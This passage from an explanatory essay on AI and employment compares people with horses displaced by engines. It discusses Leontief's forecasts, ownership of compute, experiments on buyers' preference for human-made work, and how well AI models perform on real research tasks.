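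Even if that is right, the supply of good checkers could shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it in entry-level jobs, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over those jobs. Experts may also train their own replacements by recording what they know. A shortage would raise pay for the remaining checkers, but only until companies trusted AI to check its own work. It wouldn't help young people who couldn't get the training.

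### When wages are not the main income

A person can live well on a low wage if they have another income. In the earlier example with 9,900 units of compute, wages came to £100 and the owners of compute received £9,900. A 5 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise £495. Shared equally among workers, this would give them almost five times what they earned in wages.

Restrepo suggests using some of the income from compute to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the proceeds. Barnett forecasts that wages may fall below subsistence after AGI, but he expects many people to live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

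Competition for land shows why ownership matters. Suppose a worker earns £50 a day and spends £20 of it on food. AI companies then start buying farmland for data centres and solar panels, and the price of her food rises to £60. Her wage hasn't changed, and Restrepo's formula may still describe it correctly, but she can no longer afford the same food. Owning the field that grew her food would protect her, as owning the farm would have protected the labourers in the earlier village example.

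Restrepo argues that people as a group would be better off than before AGI even without any income from compute, because their combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would be higher. Someone who owns no land would depend on taxes and transfers for a share of the income from it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to keep workers' pay below what their work is worth. These owners could also use that power to block the transfers. Barnett thinks people who own property could eventually lose their wealth too, through expropriation or violent revolution.

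## Are people in the position the horses were in?

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that computers would do to workers what tractors had done to horses. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses farm horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 tons a year while its owner replaces 100 horses with tractors, one horse at a time. The harvest per horse rises from 10 tons to 1,000 by the time only one is left. Output per worker could rise in the same way while employers needed fewer and fewer people.

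### What Leontief predicted

Leontief argued that steam engines and motors replaced muscle but still needed someone to guide them, so employers needed people's minds more than before and wages rose for two centuries. Computers, he said, were beginning to replace the guidance too. He made this argument to general readers in *The Distribution of Work and Income* (Scientific American, September 1982) and repeated it in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces.

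In the chapter he denied that a worker who loses one job must be able to find another, since this was plainly untrue of horses. Lower wages could delay replacement, just as a smaller ration of oats could have kept some horses in work longer. But engineers can keep improving machines, while wages and rations can fall only so far. He expected competition, which had raised wages and the labour share for generations, to start reducing them.

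American unemployment was above 10 per cent when the 1982 article appeared, and stayed there until the following June. It has mostly been far lower since, and was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared, though *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that they haven't risen much above their 1979 level. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) concludes that Leontief was wrong about unemployment but right to worry about inequality and the prospects of low-skilled workers.

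Other forecasts of the time also overestimated job losses. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) criticises a team that projected that office automation could remove up to 40 per cent of clerical jobs in finance and insurance by 2000. The team had assumed that clerks' duties would stay the same, and gave little weight to the chance that cheaper clerical work would lead firms to want more of it. At Bell Canada, by contrast, changes such as direct dialling reduced the labour needed for a given output between 1952 and 1972, but output grew so fast that employment rose in all four occupations that researchers examined. Leontief himself later took a milder view, concluding in a 1986 book with Duchin that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

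Predictions about horses also had a poor record. A horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, so when canals spread through England from about 1750, some observers expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to move many more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. Someone who concluded from canals and railways that there would always be new work for horses would have been badly wrong by 1930. Leontief's argument depended on a machine that could do nearly all of a worker's job, and the computers of 1982 could do only a small part of most jobs. His failed forecast is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if such a machine arrived.

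### People can use new tools

Unlike horses, people can operate the machines that take over their work. Tabarrok points out that farmers still make plenty of money even though food prices have plummeted, because machines let each farmer produce much more. He expects AI to lead to new tools that raise people's output in the same way. People can also change jobs. He suggests that if AI takes over the work of research assistants, each assistant could run a laboratory staffed by AI.

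Horses gained from some inventions, such as the canal boat and the mowing machine, but they depended on people to find them new work. People can find their own, which is an advantage, but how long it lasts depends on how quickly they learn new tasks compared with AI. A company that trains an AI to manage a laboratory can run thousands of copies of it, while each new human manager needs years of experience.

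As in Trammell's model, better tools for workers also have to compete for investment with machines that need no workers. A discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a simple formula for the effect on wages. Let *g_h* be the yearly improvement in technology that workers use, *g_r* the yearly improvement in fully automatic machines, and *a* the share that workers receive of what they and their tools produce. Then

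wage growth = [g_h − (1 − a) × g_r] / a

Economists traditionally put *a* at about two thirds, which gives:

| Improvement in workers' technology | Improvement in automatic machines | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2% a year | Up 2% a year |
| 2% a year | 6% a year | None |
| 2% a year | 10% a year | Down 2% a year |

Workers' technology doesn't have to keep pace with automation, but it must improve at least a third as fast to stop wages from falling.

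### People and AI are imperfect substitutes

Tabarrok argues that engines were about equally superior to horses at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies greatly between tasks. He compares this with the difference between workers with and without degrees. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can swap one input for another, is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 for these two groups. If it were exactly 2, a hundredfold increase in graduates relative to non-graduates would raise non-graduates' pay tenfold relative to graduates'. If AI were no easier to substitute for people than graduates are for non-graduates, a large increase in AI would make an hour of human work much more valuable relative to an hour of AI work.

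But early tractors were also imperfect substitutes for horses, because they could plough but not weed between rows. In 1915 a tractor maker still assured farmers in a sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The elasticity of 2 also describes people with different schooling, and non-graduates are not being engineered to do everything a graduate can. AI companies, however, are trying to remove the weaknesses that make AI an imperfect substitute, and they have the most to gain where human work is expensive.

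Employers may also rearrange work to suit machines. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* observed that cities rebuilt their roads for cars, leaving nowhere to tie up a horse, so horses became less useful even though they were as strong as before. Similarly, someone whose job is mostly talking to colleagues might get less done if AI replaced nearly all of them.

Tabarrok accepts that his argument could fail. In his worst case, fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers without making society much richer. He thinks this is unlikely and expects AI to raise incomes far more, giving people more to spend on each other's work.

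### People own the machines and can vote

Horses had no money, and when their owners saved money by switching to tractors, they spent it on things that horses couldn't supply. People own AI, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of what they gain from it on whatever remains least automated. He notes that Google has made many people more productive, but they spend the extra income on restaurants and health care, not on Google.

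Leontief used a prosperous Iowa farm to show how well owning the machines can work. Around 1932, the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 machines did most of the work. At the going hourly rate, the family's labour might have earned less than before, but income from its machinery more than made up the difference. However, as Conversable Economist points out, farming's share of American workers fell from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent over those years. About nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming and had no share in its machines.

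Ownership is still very unequal. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a warning from Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, that the richest 1 per cent of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90 per cent. Fink also says that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. Even for those who do, a dividend differs from a wage because it depends on what they own, and they would receive it whether or not anyone needed their work.

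People, unlike horses, could vote to share the income more widely. Leontief joked that if horses could have joined the Republicans or Democrats, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture at the expense of the defence budget. His serious proposals were shorter hours, earlier retirement and payments to supplement wages. Such policies can protect people's incomes without making their work more valuable. But some of workers' political power comes from the threat to stop working. Lichtenberg reports Restrepo as saying that the economy would collapse today if half the workforce stopped working, but that with AGI "we would not be missed".

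Farmers also decided how many horses to breed, so the number of horses fell along with the work. Most parents today don't have children for their labour. If demand for human work collapsed, pay and employment would fall long before the population did, if the population fell at all.

### Will buyers pay for a person?

Millions of American horses still have a role because a race or a riding lesson requires a horse. Some jobs might likewise require a person. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* suggests that once machines replace brains as well as muscles, people can add value only through "our smiles" and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do.

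In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans than for work made by AI. Experiments with real money give less reason to think people would actually pay more.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe it was Brown's. Halfway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus the readers would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. Those told that ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. Even the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing didn't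 offer more for it. These readers had already started the story, however, and the label might have more effect on what people choose to read.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers began with a plain black-and-white game and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions to improve it, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-only games, another AI wrote one set of instructions and never tested the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, and the designers earned that amount.

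Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by amateurs. They also offered less for games by professionals, including graphic designers and game developers, than for the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative than either group's, although Leontief had thought creative imagination was the one human faculty machines couldn't replace. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the amateurs had expected to beat it by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

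Revealing who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers recalled 92.8 per cent of the labels correctly, so they had noticed them. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

This is strong evidence against a human advantage in taste, at least for simple games, but weaker evidence about the human touch. An AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between games made by a person with AI and games made by AI alone. They also had little chance to care about the designer after playing for only a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far their results apply to markets with stars, such as music and books.

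People may care more about who made a physical object. In an experiment Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. AI art may also help human artists. In the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued a picture labelled as human-made more highly when they compared it with pictures labelled as AI-made. But in *The Creativity of AI*, bidders offered more for AI versions of commissioned watercolour landscapes than for the human ones.

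A preference for human work does little for workers if buyers can't recognise such work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if they had picked it as a favourite, and the effect was similar for AI-made pictures. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of favourites were AI-made.

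Labels can solve that problem, as they do for Harris Tweed, but they don't guarantee enough buyers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers on an online marketplace that has required labels on AI images since it first allowed them in December 2022. Samuel Goldberg, one of the researchers, calls the possibility of AI squeezing people out of such markets "a real policy concern". *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for verifying human work, but acknowledges that Cara, a portfolio website that bans AI images, has not yet provided evidence of a lasting price premium.

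Few of these experiments involve personal services, where the preference might be strongest. According to Imas, Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited comfortable seats and ceramic cups as well as handwritten notes, so it is hard to tell how much customers cared about the baristas.

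### How many jobs could that demand support?

Nearly 50 million Americans work in what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. He includes teaching, care, hospitality and therapy. That is a little under a third of American employment, which is roughly 160 million. But many customers in this sector mainly want a result. A patient may enjoy a nurse's company and still accept a machine that gives the right drug at the right time. A rough estimate therefore depends on how many of these jobs buyers would insist on giving to people:

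| Jobs that buyers reserve for people | Number | Share of current employment |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 5 million | 3% |
| Half | 25 million | 16% |
| All | 50 million | 31% |

Americans kept about 5.5 million horses for recreation, showing and racing in 2017, which is 20 per cent of the number of horses and mules they had in 1910. The same share of American jobs would be 32 million. But most of those horses are supported by their owners' other income, while a person in such a job would have to be paid enough to live on.

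Spending could also grow. If the average person has an income of *y* and spends a fraction *s* of it on human work, and each worker earns *w*, then

jobs per person = s × y / w

Suppose the average income is £100,000, people spend 2 per cent of it on human work, and workers earn £25,000. That supports 8 jobs for every 100 people. If AI raised average income tenfold and nothing else changed, there would be 80 jobs for every 100 people. But if that share also fell to 0.2 per cent, there would still be only 8.

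Imas expects this kind of spending to hold up because richer people already do more of it. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also argues that people never get enough of what others can't have. In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others would be randomly excluded from buying it.

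A comment below his essay, evidently by Trammell, gives a good reason for doubt. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers ever since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is now close to zero, presumably because inventors have given people so many other things to buy. So what rich people buy today doesn't show what everyone would buy after AI had made them rich and created many new products. Imas, by contrast, thinks artisans lost their customers because most households needed the cheaper factory goods, and that people whose basic needs cost little will again pay for human work.

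Restrepo adds that machines may become good enough to outweigh buyers' preference for human work. Suppose a diner would pay £10 extra for a meal because people cooked and served it. If a machine's meal is better in other ways that are worth £15 to him, he will choose the machine at the same price. But better machines can't win over a buyer who insists on a person. People still follow human chess championships, for example, although programs have been far stronger than any human for two decades. But only a few players can live on their prize money.

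### Is AI a railway or an engine?

People would need such a niche only if AI could do most other work. The railway created more work for horses than it eliminated, but the internal combustion engine replaced them almost everywhere. In some occupations, AI's effects so far look more like the railway's.

Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. AI can spot a possible tumour, but hospitals still need radiologists for the rest of the job. An ageing population accounts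 for part of the shortage, so the shortage doesn't show that AI raised demand.

The data centres that run AI have created work for construction workers and electricians, who benefit from AI much as carters benefited from the railway. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on American data centres earn an average of about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than those on other projects. The United States will need about 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade, as well as replacements for 200,000 who are expected to retire.

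In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI will greatly amplify people's abilities instead of replacing them. He told a conference of AI researchers in July that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, but says that if AI can improve itself, its future effects could be very different from its past ones.

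AI models still show large gaps when tested on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

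Some gaps are closing quickly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models.

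A company can't replace a researcher with an agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks, especially if the tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project has four tasks and the chance of success is the same for each, whatever happens in the others:

| Success rate on each task | Chance of completing all four unaided |
|---|---|
| 23% | 0.3% |
| 46% | 4% |
| 79% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% |

People might therefore remain essential through years of rapid progress and then become much less essential within a short time. For now, OpenAI evidently values what its researchers add, since the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, several times what most people earn in a day.

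A decline in employment may appear first in hiring, just as the decline in horses appeared first in the number of colts. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. English bootmaking also shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. But a young person who can't get a programming job can train for something else, and employers may have had reasons other than AI to hire fewer beginners. The gap is a warning about certain occupations and doesn't show that people in general are becoming unnecessary.

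Much of the work people could move to is physical, and robots have spread furthest where the job is narrow or a company controls the surroundings. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses, but still employed about 1.5 million people. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they can't help them with their luggage. No robot in general use can do the range of tasks an electrician or a nurse does in a day.

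In desk work, AI looks more like the early tractor than the railway. Better locomotives could never have made it worthwhile to lay track to every door and across every field. AI's weaknesses are more like the tractor's steel wheels and low body. Engineers can work on them one at a time, though they may not fix them all, and each improvement can quickly reach every user.

The outlook for physical work depends on how adaptable robots become. If they remain limited to narrow jobs, people who lose desk jobs could move into building, repair and care, where demand might grow as AI makes society richer. Their arrival could still push down pay, as newcomers did in hand weaving. If robots become as adaptable as people, AI will be as general a substitute for workers as the engine was for horses, and it will be able to do almost every job except those that customers want a person to do.
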